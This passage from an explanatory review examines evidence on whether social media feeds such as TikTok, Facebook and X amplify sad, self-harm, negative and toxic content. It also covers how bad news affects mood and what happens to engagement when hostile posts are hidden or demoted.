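By this measure, TikTok amplified sad videos by roughly 160% in the first case and 110% in the second. These figures use the user's own history as the baseline, so they are not comparable with an amplification ratio based on a chronological feed. They also exaggerate how disproportionate the algorithm's response was, because the history included videos the account had skipped. The 4.9% figure greatly understates the preference shown by an account that watches sad videos twice and skips most other subjects.

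A recommender that learns from viewing time should respond like this to almost any subject, so an account that rewatched only sailing videos would probably see a similar jump in sailing videos. To find out whether TikTok favours sadness in particular, an auditor would need a second set of accounts that rewatch a cheerful or neutral subject at the same rate. If both subjects rose from 5% to 13%, the cause would be personalisation alone. If sailing rose only to 8%, there would be some evidence of selection for negative content. Amnesty International's baseline accounts instead measure how much sad content TikTok recommends to someone who has shown no interest in it.

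A 13% share of 402 independent videos would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but these videos came from only two accounts, so the true uncertainty is larger. Reviewers counted a video as sad only if they agreed, which probably made the reported shares too low.

### Popular videos and personal ones

The sad videos that TikTok recommended had fewer views and comments than the harmless ones, and the self-harm videos had fewer likes as well. Amnesty International suggests that personalisation allows such videos to reach users without being popular. By contrast, Brady and colleagues' engagement-based feed on Bluesky started from posts that were already popular across the platform. Negative content can therefore reach a feed in at least two ways, through general popularity and through personalisation. A platform that demoted popular angry posts might still recommend negative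 content through personalisation.

Film ratings also suggest that upsetting material is often less popular on average. Kovacs and colleagues combined 22.9 million film ratings with warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website where people report potentially distressing scenes. For seven of the ten most common warnings, films with the warning had lower ratings than films without it. Films with blood or gore scored 0.15 points lower on a scale that runs up to 5, while films with sad endings scored 0.05 points higher. An algorithm that recommended the best-rated films to everyone would tend to show less gore and very slightly more sad endings. But people usually choose a film deliberately and rate it afterwards, so ratings are weak evidence of which videos make someone pause while scrolling.

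### A 19-fold increase

A second TikTok audit, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Harm, attracted attention in December 2026. It investigated "looksmaxxing", a trend in which young men try to change their appearance, sometimes by dangerous means such as extreme diets and unregulated drugs. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos...* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers created six accounts registered to 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland, and collected 6,781 recommended posts over two hours of scrolling.

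In the second hour, seven in ten recommendations concerned body image or looksmaxxing, and the researchers judged that one in four broke TikTok's rules. Recommendations about suicide and self-harm were 19 times as common as in the first hour. Three of the six accounts received many of these close together towards the end, and one received none.

The campaign page, Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, presents the 19-fold increase as the result of simulating "worsening body anxiety". This description omits that the accounts also paused on and liked videos about suicide and self-harm, which Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) reports. Much of the increase may have been a response to those likes, so the audit only weakly supports Pixel Magazine's claim that the algorithm had itself learned to link body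 anxiety with suicidal thoughts. One account received suicide or self-harm content within five minutes, probably before it had liked much, which is better evidence for such a link.

A ratio of 19 also doesn't show the number of videos, which could have risen from 2 to 38 or from 20 to 380. The figure of one rule-breaking post every 29 seconds depends on how fast the accounts scrolled. Six accounts scrolling for two hours each would have spent an average of about six seconds on a post. Someone who watched each post for 20 seconds would see a rule-breaking one about every 80 seconds in the same feed.

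These problems do not excuse the recommendations. TikTok bans content that promotes self-harm and should show very little of it to an account registered to a 13-year-old, even if the user has liked such videos before. The audit is better evidence that TikTok failed to protect vulnerable users than that its feed generally favors distressing content.

TikTok has said little about the details of these findings. When Amnesty International asked in March 2025 what had changed since its previous investigation, the company listed well-being measures, most of which already existed. TikTok did not comment on the new findings before publication. It has told European regulators that it tries to prevent concentrated runs of videos on subjects such as sadness and hopelessness, but Amnesty International saw no sign of such efforts in its three manual tests. In reply to the looksmaxxing audit, a spokesperson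 said that the test did not reflect how teenagers typically use TikTok and pointed to the safety features on teen accounts. The company also objected that six simulated accounts cannot represent every teenager.

### From test accounts to real users

That objection is correct about how common such feeds are. To estimate the average amount of distressing content that users see, a researcher needs two quantities for every viewing habit:

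average exposure = sum of (share of users with the habit × share of distressing videos in the resulting feed)

An audit with test accounts estimates only the second quantity, for whatever habit the researchers chose, and leaves the first unknown.

Test accounts can also show more or fewer sad videos than a real teenager would see. Real teenagers get bored, watch football clips and send jokes to friends, which would dilute the sad videos. But they may also save, comment on and repost sad videos and follow the people who make them. Amnesty International's automated accounts did none of this, and sad and self-harm videos together made up at most 21.4% of their recommendations, well below the level in the manual tests. Amnesty International attributes part of the difference to videos that had disappeared from TikTok before the software could replay them. Feedback probably contributed too, because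 the researcher in the manual tests kept reacting to each new batch of videos, while the automated accounts stopped reacting once collection began.

Screen recordings of real feeds show what a child saw and how long each video stayed on the screen. Revealing Reality's *infinite scroll* draws on such recordings from children, including a 14-year-old who spends an average of three and a half hours a day on his "For You" feed. Researchers would need recordings from a large, representative sample to estimate averages.

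TikTok could answer the question with its own data. According to a sealed document first reported by Bloomberg and described in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company withheld a safety change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, to measure the effect on engagement. US senators have since questioned the company about the experiment (Bell, 2026, *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment that held back an algorithm safety*). The group included a teenager who died, though this does not prove that the change would have prevented the death. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with everyone else would show how the change affected what real people saw, which test accounts cannot do.

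The evidence on YouTube and Instagram is thinner. *Recommending Toxicity* (2024), from DCU Anti-Bullying Centre, used five test accounts on YouTube Shorts and five on TikTok, each on its own blank phone. It studied content from the "manosphere", a group of online communities hostile to feminism. Such videos can be hateful without being sad, and a boy who agrees with them may find them encouraging, so they are a poor guide to distressing content.

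For Instagram, the best-known figures come from the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. Of about 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months, more than 2,000 (roughly 13%, or about 11 a day) related to suicide, depression or self-harm. The coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. Meta, which owns Instagram, called the content "nuanced and complicated" and said that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves. These figures describe a real person over a long period, so they avoid the main weakness of test accounts. But they do not show how much of the material came from the ranking and how much from accounts she followed or searches she made, and a single case cannot show what other users see.

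### Do people see this content because they look for it?

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that public debate exaggerates how much harmful content people see and how much algorithms are to blame. They reviewed research on false and extremist content and found that average exposure is low and that most of it occurs among a small minority who are strongly motivated to look for such content. For example, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. Budak and colleagues think the evidence suggests that algorithms, on average, move people towards more moderate content and offer extreme content mainly to those who have sought it out.

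They also warn against citing large numbers without a denominator. Before the 2016 US election, Russian propaganda posts reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but by one estimate they were only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. The same caution applies to the 19-fold increase on TikTok.

Budak and colleagues explicitly exclude effects on mental health from their argument, so it would be unfair to treat the TikTok audits as a refutation. But people often make the argument about harmful content in general, so it is worth asking whether the same pattern holds for distressing content.

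Negative content is probably concentrated in a small share of users' feeds on these platforms too. SmartNews and TikTok both adjusted feeds to past behaviour, which should produce a few very negative feeds and many ordinary ones. Suppose that distressing videos make up 16% of the feed for 2% of users and 0.5% for everyone else. The average would be only 0.8%, but that small group would account for about 40% of all exposure if everyone watched the same number of videos. An accurate average would therefore give almost no information about the people most at risk.

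There is much less support for the claim that people seek this content out. *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that roughly a third of secondary school students in England had seen self-harm content online in the previous month. Most had not searched for it, and it usually reached them through their feeds. In a French survey of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25, commissioned by Amnesty International, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content, but only one in five said they had succeeded.

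Both surveys rely on respondents' memory and on what they count as self-harm or toxic content. They also measure how many people see any such content, so a small group could be seeing most of it. Still, the surveys are evidence from real users, and they make it hard to argue that teenagers see self-harm content only because they want to.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as seeking. Subscribing to an extremist channel is a deliberate choice, but someone who watches a sad video twice after a bad day at school may not have chosen anything, and TikTok's algorithm can still treat both actions as signs of interest. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between impulsive and deliberate preferences, and in the TikTok tests an impulsive signal was enough to change a feed within minutes.

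Budak and colleagues are closer to the auditors on policy than they first appear. They want platforms held accountable for exposure among the people who see the most false and extreme content, because the risk of real-world harm is greatest among them. For distressing videos, that would mean judging TikTok by its most troubling feeds rather than its average one.

The argument from low exposure does not apply to ordinary bad news. Extremist videos are rare, but about one in eight news posts in Talaga and colleagues' Facebook data was negative, and nearly everyone who follows the news sees some bad news every day. Even a slight ranking preference for such common content would affect most users, including those who have never lingered on a sad video.

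## What does negative news do to mood, and do people turn away from it?

Negative news makes people feel worse right after they see it, but experiments have not established how long the feeling lasts. Some readers respond by leaving, while others read more bad news. A negative post could therefore raise engagement over the next few seconds but lower it over the next few months.

### A few minutes of bad news

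In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to negative or neutral news and then ask how they feel. Garcia Campos and Lempert (2025), in *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, showed participants a two-minute report about either a car crash or a change in train schedules, then had them write about their feelings for two minutes. Buchanan, Aknin and colleagues (2021), in *Brief exposure to social media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, had participants either read a live Twitter feed about the pandemic for at least two minutes or watch a four-minute video of a YouTube creator reacting to pandemic news. Their control groups saw nothing. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, asked people to read either two unusually negative web pages or two neutral ones.

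| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the negative material |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia Campos and Lempert, students | 74 | Negative feelings rose by 0.69 standard deviations |
| Garcia Campos and Lempert, online sample | 229 | Negative feelings rose by 0.88 standard deviations |
| Buchanan and colleagues, Twitter | 299 | Positive feelings were 0.42 standard deviations lower |
| Buchanan and colleagues, YouTube | 603 | Positive feelings were 0.40 standard deviations lower |
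| Kelly and Sharot, web pages | 102 | Mood was lower, with page type explaining about 15% of the variation left after adjustments |

The first two rows compare the same people before and after the video, and the others compare separate groups, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable. Garcia Campos and Lempert's measure of negative feelings runs from 10 to 50, and the average in the online sample rose from 13.4 to 18.9. The crash report clearly made people feel worse, but most still felt far from terrible. The writing task may also have strengthened the effect, and people scrolling through a feed rarely stop to describe their emotions.

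In both of Buchanan and colleagues' studies, negative feelings were 0.19 points higher on a five-point scale after pandemic news. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but two such similar estimates suggest a small increase.

In their Dutch replication, Dubèl and colleagues recorded muscle activity, which is harder to exaggerate than a mood rating. They found activity associated with unpleasant emotion during negative news. Longer exposure had a similar effect in *Negative affect mediates the association between negative news exposure and eye-tracking measures*, in which 42 students watched 15 minutes of negative clips on one visit and 15 minutes of control clips on another, about a week apart. Their mood worsened after the negative clips.

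Good news does not reliably improve mood. *Staying informed without a cost* found that positive news produced no better mood than neutral news and made no difference to the hormonal response to a stressful task or to how much people remembered a day later. But positive stories may soften the effect of negative ones. Buchanan and Sandstrom (2023), in *Buffering the effects of bad news*, showed people short clips about a terrorist attack, either alone or followed by clips of people being kind. Mood worsened less when people also saw the clips of kindness. In one of the studies, clips of kindness after a different attack helped about as much as clips of kindness after the same one. A feed's effect on mood may therefore depend on which posts follow the bad news as well as on how much bad news there is.

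Bad news can also affect how people think about unrelated matters. *Can watching the news impact your mental health?* (Noetel, 2026) cites research in which 14 minutes of negative television news led viewers to catastrophise about their own worries. But a worse mood does not necessarily change decisions. Garcia Campos and Lempert's online participants chose a risky gamble over a certain $5 in 48.1% of trials after the car crash report, compared with 47.7% after the train report. The money was hypothetical, so participants may have been less careful than they would be with real money.

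In all these mood comparisons, participants rated their feelings during the session, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts ten minutes or the rest of the day.

### Does low mood lead people to negative pages?

Kelly and Sharot tested whether mood also affects how much negative content people view. They first collected browsing histories from 734 people in two studies and used a word list to score how negative the text of each page was. People in a worse mood before browsing visited slightly more negative pages. People who visited more negative pages also felt slightly worse afterwards, after adjustment for their earlier mood.

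The experiment in the table then tested for causes. After reading the assigned pages and rating their mood, participants browsed freely for ten minutes. Those who had read negative pages chose more negative ones, by 0.44 standard deviations. (The paper appears to print the two groups' average moods the wrong way round, but its regression and text agree that negative pages lowered mood.)

Kelly and Sharot conclude that low mood and negative browsing reinforce each other. Their evidence that negative pages lower mood is strong, because they randomly assigned the pages people read. Their evidence that low mood leads people to negative pages is weaker, because they did not randomise mood. Someone who has just read about a murder may look up the trial out of curiosity rather than low mood. A better test would lower people's mood without giving them a subject to look up, perhaps by playing sad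 music, and then record what they read.

The loop between low mood and negative browsing also appears weak. In the larger browsing study, a mood one standard deviation lower was associated with viewing pages 0.097 standard deviations more negative. Viewing pages one standard deviation more negative was associated with a mood 0.093 standard deviations lower afterwards. If both associations were causal, a one-standard-deviation drop in mood would lead to a further drop of only about 0.009 standard deviations (0.097 × 0.093), and the next drop would be even smaller.

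A recommendation algorithm could strengthen the loop by changing the feed a lot in response to a small change in behaviour, as TikTok's did when test accounts rewatched sad videos. Kelly and Sharot raise this possibility but could not test it, because they scored only text and their method could not capture pages behind a password, which include most social media feeds.

They also labelled search results to show whether each page tends to make people feel better or worse. With labels, people chose fewer negative pages, though the result only just reached statistical significance. In a follow-up, 200 people reported better moods after visiting pages with more positive labels. But all of them saw labels and chose their own pages, so the follow-up does not show how much the labels themselves improved mood.

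### The Facebook contagion experiment

In the best-known experiment on feeds and emotion, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*) changed the News Feeds of 689,003 Facebook users for one week in January 2012. They were testing whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts, an effect called emotional contagion. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer posts containing negative words. Each had its own control group, which lost a similar number of posts chosen without regard to emotion (Bit by Bit, *Emotional Contagion*).

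The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts:

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

All four changes fit the contagion hypothesis, but none exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. The posts averaged about 40 words, so a fall of 0.10 percentage points in the share of positive words means one fewer positive word in every 25 posts. Effects this small are detectable only because about 155,000 people in each group posted.

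The experiment also measured what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt. Someone who sees a friend's bad news may use sad words out of sympathy without feeling much sadder. As described earlier, the word lists also ignored context. So the effect on feelings could be larger or smaller than the effect on words.

Hiding emotional posts also made Facebook users write less. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote only 0.3% fewer.

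The experiment became notorious because Facebook had not asked users for specific consent or let them opt out. The researchers relied on the company's general Data Use Policy. Cornell University, where two of them worked or studied, had decided that its ethics review did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, noted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on human research. Verma defended the decision to publish but expressed concern that the data collection may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and opting out. The effect's tiny size does not remove the ethical objection, because the researchers could not have known it in advance.

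### Twitter and mood in everyday life

In experience sampling, people report how they feel several times a day during their normal lives. Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht (2024), in *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, surveyed 252 American Twitter users this way, five times a day for a week in 2021. In each survey, participants reported whether they had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes and how they had felt.

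The researchers compared each person's moments on Twitter with their other moments, so the results do not simply reflect unhappy people using Twitter more.

| Feeling | Difference when people had used Twitter |
|---|---|
| Well-being | −0.10 standard deviations |
| Outrage | +0.19 standard deviations |
| Boredom | +0.22 standard deviations |
| Sense of belonging | +0.11 standard deviations |
| Anxiety | No clear difference |

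Well-being was 0.15 standard deviations higher when people had recently talked to someone in person. It was lower by two-thirds of that amount when they had used Twitter, although some participants felt better when they had used it.

These comparisons do not show that Twitter caused the changes. The analysis adjusted for feelings in the previous survey, but surveys were at least two hours apart, and a bad phone call in between could both lower someone's mood and send them to Twitter. Well-being was 0.25 standard deviations lower when people used Twitter to distract themselves from stress, which fits this explanation well because the stress presumably came first.

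The surveys did not record which tweets people saw, so the study is also weak evidence about negative content. People were more outraged when they went to Twitter for information, which could be because the news upset them or because they tend to check Twitter when something upsetting has happened. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues abandoned their registered hypotheses after seeing the data, so their analysis is best treated as exploratory.

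### Is doomscrolling a cause of distress?

Doomscrolling means repeatedly reading negative or threatening content online and finding it hard to stop. Li and Yin (2026), in *Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults*, reviewed 44 studies and combined results from 21 of them. People who scored higher on doomscrolling questionnaires tended to report more anxiety and depression (a correlation of 0.35 for each) and more general distress (0.51). They also reported lower well-being and life satisfaction.

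A correlation of 0.35 is substantial by the standards of media research, but most of the studies surveyed people only once, so the correlation could arise because anxious people check the news more. Li and Yin rate the certainty of every combined result as very low and do not claim a causal effect. Four of the five studies of distress came from Türkiye. Results for depression varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a weak negative correlation to a strong positive one.

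Doomscrolling questionnaires partly measure poor self-control in the face of distress, because doomscrolling includes being unable to stop an unpleasant activity. Poor self-control of this kind would correlate with anxiety even if the news were harmless.

Studies that measure how much people read, without asking whether they can stop, mostly find weaker links:

- In Kelly and Sharot's browsing data, the correlation between negative pages and psychological symptoms was about 0.13, which corresponds to less than 2% of the variation in symptoms.
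- *Effects of Exposure to COVID-19 News and Information*, which combines 47 studies with 89,826 participants, reports only a small link between media exposure and adverse psychological reactions.
- In *Digital media engagement and its relationship with depression severity*, based on surveys of roughly 2,000 people at a time, reading serious news was almost unrelated to depression between 2020 and 2023. By 2025, people who read more of it had slightly lower depression scores.
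- *Examining the Association Between Internet Use and Perceived Stress in Adults* tracked people's actual web use, and those who spent more time on news reported less stress.

Stressed people may stay away from news, which could explain the last result without news being relaxing. Such avoidance could hide a harmful effect, because the people whom news upsets most would read little of it. If anxiety makes some people check the news more, that would make news look more harmful than it is. Both biases can be present at once, so a correlation, whether near zero or large, is poor evidence of whether news is harmful.

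Longitudinal studies provide somewhat better evidence because they record which change came first. Noetel describes one that followed thousands of Americans, in which media exposure predicted later stress, which in turn predicted more exposure. A worsening crisis could still increase both.

### A lead of a few seconds

Negative news may attract people only very briefly. In *The Paradox of Negative News*, participants used a realistic social media feed containing real news, which software had classified by how positive or negative it was. They were more likely to engage with negative news at first, but the difference disappeared after a few seconds. Engagement with positive news declined more slowly.

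This matters for ranking because platforms can record both the moment a user stops scrolling and the time they stay. In this invented example, 1,000 people see each of two posts:

| Behaviour | Negative post | Positive post |
|---|---|---|
| Stop scrolling | 300 | 260 |
| Still looking after 3 seconds | 180 | 180 |
| Still looking after 10 seconds | 80 | 100 |

A ranker trained to predict whether people stop at a post would put the negative post first, while one trained to predict ten-second views would put the positive post first. Both would be correct, because they predict different behaviour by the same people.

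A difference over a few seconds only indirectly supports the preprint's claim that people later avoid negative news, since someone may look away from a sad story because they learned enough from the headline. The pattern also may not extend to other negative content, because a furious argument with new replies gives people more reason to stay than a short report of a train crash.

### Leaving, switching and avoiding

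Browsing records suggest that some bad news makes people stop reading. Petrova (2026), in *Democrats and Republicans show different reactions to unfavorable news*, reports on a study by Heseltine, Barnehl and Wojcieszak of more than 27 million web visits by 2,462 American adults over nine months in 2019. The researchers trained software to detect from an article's title whether the article was negative towards Democrats or Republicans.

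Democrats and Republicans both ended their news sessions sooner after reading an article that was negative about their own party. Democrats reading a mainstream outlet were also slightly more likely to switch to a left-leaning one. After reading a negative article about the other party, members of both parties read a larger share of political and economic news, and more negative stories, before closing the browser.

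People reacted less uniformly to a run of bad headlines. When recent news was bad for their side, Democrats read as much news as usual but chose more stories on topics such as sport and entertainment. Republicans read slightly more news, mainly from conservative outlets. So people can avoid unwelcome news without reading less news overall, and a platform that counted only total visits would miss the change.

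The study covered desktop browsing during a year when coverage was consistently worse for Republicans, so the difference between the parties may not be permanent. People also chose the articles themselves, and someone short of time may glance at a political headline and leave for reasons unrelated to its tone. Still, the contrast between the two targets fits the earlier evidence that criticism of opponents attracts clicks, and it suggests that criticism of one's own side can make people leave the site.

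Surveys show that many people deliberately avoid the news. According to Politis' *Four in Ten Avoid Bad News in the Morning*, the Reuters Institute's 2025 Digital News Report found that around 40% of people worldwide avoid news, the highest share it had recorded. Their reasons included worse moods and feeling overwhelmed or helpless. Pew Research Center (2025) found that US adults were generally more likely to say that news gives them negative feelings than positive ones.

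Such answers describe news in general, and people who say they avoid it may still read the alarming headlines they see. Avoidance can also be selective. In *News avoidance or curation?*, Wu-Ouyang, Lu and Chen (2025) surveyed 834 people twice about news on Facebook. They found that news use was indirectly linked to both avoiding and curating news, through fear of missing out and then a feeling of overload. Someone who unfollows a newspaper changes which posts the feed can rank, so their feed may become less negative even if the ranking formula stays the same.

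### First clicks and return visits

Negative news can attract a click and still drive the reader away, so how a feed ranks it could depend on what the ranker is trained to predict. If a negative headline gets more clicks but makes users less likely to return, a ranker trained to predict the first click would promote it, while one trained to predict return visits would demote it.

A small effect on returning can outweigh a larger one on clicking. Suppose that each time a user visits an app, there is a fixed chance that they will return the next day, and that once they miss a day they leave for good. Then:

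expected total clicks = clicks per visit / (1 − chance of returning)

If a reader makes ten clicks per visit and has an 80% chance of returning after each visit, the expected total is 50 clicks. If more negative posts raise clicks per visit by 2% but lower the chance of returning to 79%, the total falls to about 48.6. A drop of 0.4 percentage points, to 79.6%, would be enough to cancel out the extra clicks. A test that ended after five days would still show slightly more clicks for the more negative feed, because the losses from missed visits take time to build up.

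Return visits do not necessarily favour good news. The stress cycle that Noetel describes could bring some people back more often because they are distressed. A ranker trained on return visits could learn to show more disasters to a user who checks for them every hour, and fewer to a user who closes the app after seeing one.

### Lasting harm and possible benefits

The evidence for lasting harm is strongest for heavy exposure to coverage of extreme events. *Impact of Media-Induced Uncertainty on Mental Health* reviews research linking media coverage of wars, terrorist attacks and natural disasters to symptoms of post-traumatic stress. For example, a study cited by Shabahang and Weber found that people with more media exposure to the Paris attacks of November 2015 reported more of these symptoms. Noetel cites a review of 66 studies that found a similar pattern for disaster coverage in general.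 People who were already distressed, or who feared for someone they knew, may have watched more of the coverage, so these links probably overstate its effect.

It is uncertain whether ordinary bad news has lasting effects. Repeated small drops in mood could add up, as Buchanan and colleagues suggest, or people could recover from each one before the next. Single-session experiments cannot show which happens. In the seven-week experiment on X described earlier, switching feeds did not detectably change well-being, but the feeds differed in many ways besides the amount of bad news.

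Negative news also has benefits that mood scales do not measure. In the meta-analysis of pandemic news, exposure was more strongly linked to concern about the disease and to preventive measures than to distress. Cautious people may have followed the news more closely, so the link does not prove that news made people careful, but some worry is useful during an epidemic. Shabahang and Weber also conjecture that very distressing news might occasionally inspire personal growth or great generosity.

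Readers may be able to keep some of these benefits with less harm to their mood. Noetel recommends limiting news to set times of day. Shabahang and Weber object to a fixed limit for everyone because the amount a person can tolerate varies from day to day. They propose that readers check how they feel before, during and after reading. *Pausing to reflect during news consumption counteracts negativity biases in memory* (Sinclair, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental support for slowing down, though remembering the news in a more balanced way does not necessarily improve mood.

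An unpleasant web page can save lives, like the flood warning described earlier. Kelly and Sharot give the example of someone searching for information about smoking and cancer. They therefore advise against labelling pages by emotional effect alone, and have built a browser plug-in that also scores how much a page helps people act and how much it is likely to teach them.

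## What happens to engagement when a feed is made less negative?

Engagement usually falls slightly when researchers make a feed less hostile, but the effect differs between platforms. In two experiments that changed people's real feeds, daily use of Facebook fell by 79 and 22 seconds. Use of X appears to have fallen in a one-week experiment and rose in a six-month one. Almost all of this evidence concerns insults and political hostility, so we can infer little from it about the effect of showing people fewer sad or frightening news reports.

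These experiments test a common argument about engagement ranking. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, argued in 2021 that a company that optimises for likes, reshares and comments will keep prioritising hateful and polarising content. If she is right, removing such content should reduce engagement.

A fall in engagement is only partial evidence that people were engaging because of the negativity, since removing any highly ranked posts would probably reduce engagement. The ideal control group would lose the same number of equally high-ranked posts, chosen without regard to tone. The Facebook contagion experiment came closest to this design, and hiding negative posts in it barely reduced how much people wrote.

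### Hiding toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter adverts, and recorded two weeks of normal use. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 of them. It hid anything that a classifier scored above 0.3, which roughly means that more than three in ten human raters would call it toxic. This removed about 7% of the text the platforms served and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

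| Daily outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Adverts offered | −2.3 (27%) | −0.6 (6%), borderline | Not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 (24%) | −0.6 (13%) | Not measured |
| Reactions, posts and reposts | −0.5 (10%), borderline | No clear change | +0.2, borderline |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | No clear change |

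The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.5 minutes a day to a loss of 2.1 for Facebook, and from a loss of 2.3 minutes to a gain of 1.6 for Twitter. With a more cautious method that allows for correlation between the same person's days, the fall in a combined index of engagement across all three platforms was only borderline significant, though the fall on Facebook remained significant at the usual threshold.

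Adverts matter most to the companies, because their business depends on people viewing or clicking on them, as one of the researchers explains in ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025). Facebook places adverts between posts, and people went through about a quarter fewer posts in its feed, so they reached fewer adverts. At the 2022 prices that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite, the missing adverts on Facebook and Twitter were worth about 1.6 cents per user per day, or $6 a year, which adds up to a large sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

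When toxic posts were hidden, people opened fewer comment sections but liked and posted about as much as before. This may be because liking an insult in public can look like an endorsement, while reading the argument underneath it is private. A platform that ranked by likes might therefore see almost no loss from hiding toxic posts, while one that ranked by viewing time would have more reason to keep them.

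Participants moved about four-fifths of the time they stopped spending on the three platforms to other websites. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly social media such as Reddit. Hiding toxic posts may thus greatly reduce the time people spend on one company's platform without greatly reducing their total time on social media. A company acting alone may also lose more of its users' time than it would if its rivals made the same change.

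Participants' own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. The drop was small in absolute terms, at 0.011 points on Facebook and 0.019 on Twitter on a 0-to-1 scale, because most posts were mild to begin with. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026 and still report lower engagement and less toxic writing.

### Was toxicity the cause?

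The experiment had no control group that lost equally prominent but harmless posts, so some of the fall could have come from disturbing an optimised feed. A second experiment by the same team makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The team showed 4,120 people a small set of posts and varied how many were toxic. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although reading them earned nothing. No ranking algorithm was involved, so toxicity itself seems to have made people curious.

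People did not always want more of the posts that made them curious. The researchers asked participants how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. There was weak evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but swearing made no clear difference. Participants also found the hateful post less entertaining than the neutral one, and the profane post more entertaining than its neutral version. Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between tempting and valuable content fits the hateful post better than the profane one.

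Changes in subject matter probably do not explain the result either. A language model sorted the posts people saw into 26 topics, and hiding toxic text clearly changed the share of only two (personal finance, and films and television). The share about law, government and politics stayed about the same.

The explanation may also be technical, since the extension typically took 0.4 seconds to hide a post, and a feed that visibly jumps could put people off. *Perception of browser extension* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a new experiment by the team to test whether such delays affect people's experience of Facebook. A pilot suggested that they do not, but the researchers plan to adjust their earlier estimates if the larger experiment finds that they do.

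### Moving hostile political posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that moved posts instead of hiding them. In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and had some political content in their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these.

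In one experiment, a browser extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that most users would stop scrolling before reaching them. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group. Both lasted ten days, but the extension altered the feeds only for the last seven.

The effects below are in points on 100-point scales, compared with the control groups.

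| Feeling | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the two-point rise in warmth from a week's treatment to about three years of change in the US population. Two points out of 100 is still a small shift, and the margin of error runs from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

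The effects on emotion were larger but seem to have been brief. Participants answered questions about anger and sadness inside the feed, shortly after the point where a hostile post appeared or would have appeared. In the survey after the experiment, the groups did not clearly differ in the emotions they associated with social media. The changes did not make people feel calmer or more excited at any stage.

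The two experiments had almost equal and opposite effects even though one cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%. One likely reason, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, is that the added posts were more extreme. A platform might therefore get much of the benefit by demoting only its most hostile posts, though neither experiment tested this.

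### Did X lose engagement?

The engagement results changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes, reposts or replies. ScienceBlog and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* both report that in the published version, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

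Total engagement can fall even when people respond to a larger share of the posts they see, if they see fewer posts. For example, someone who sees 100 posts and likes 5% of them gives five likes, while someone who sees 80 and likes 6% gives 4.8. It is also uncertain whether a less hostile feed raises or lowers the share of posts people like. In the preprint, people liked 4.2% of posts in the less hostile feed and 5.0% in its control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The published finding that total use fell deserves more weight because it comes from the later analysis, but it covers only one week.

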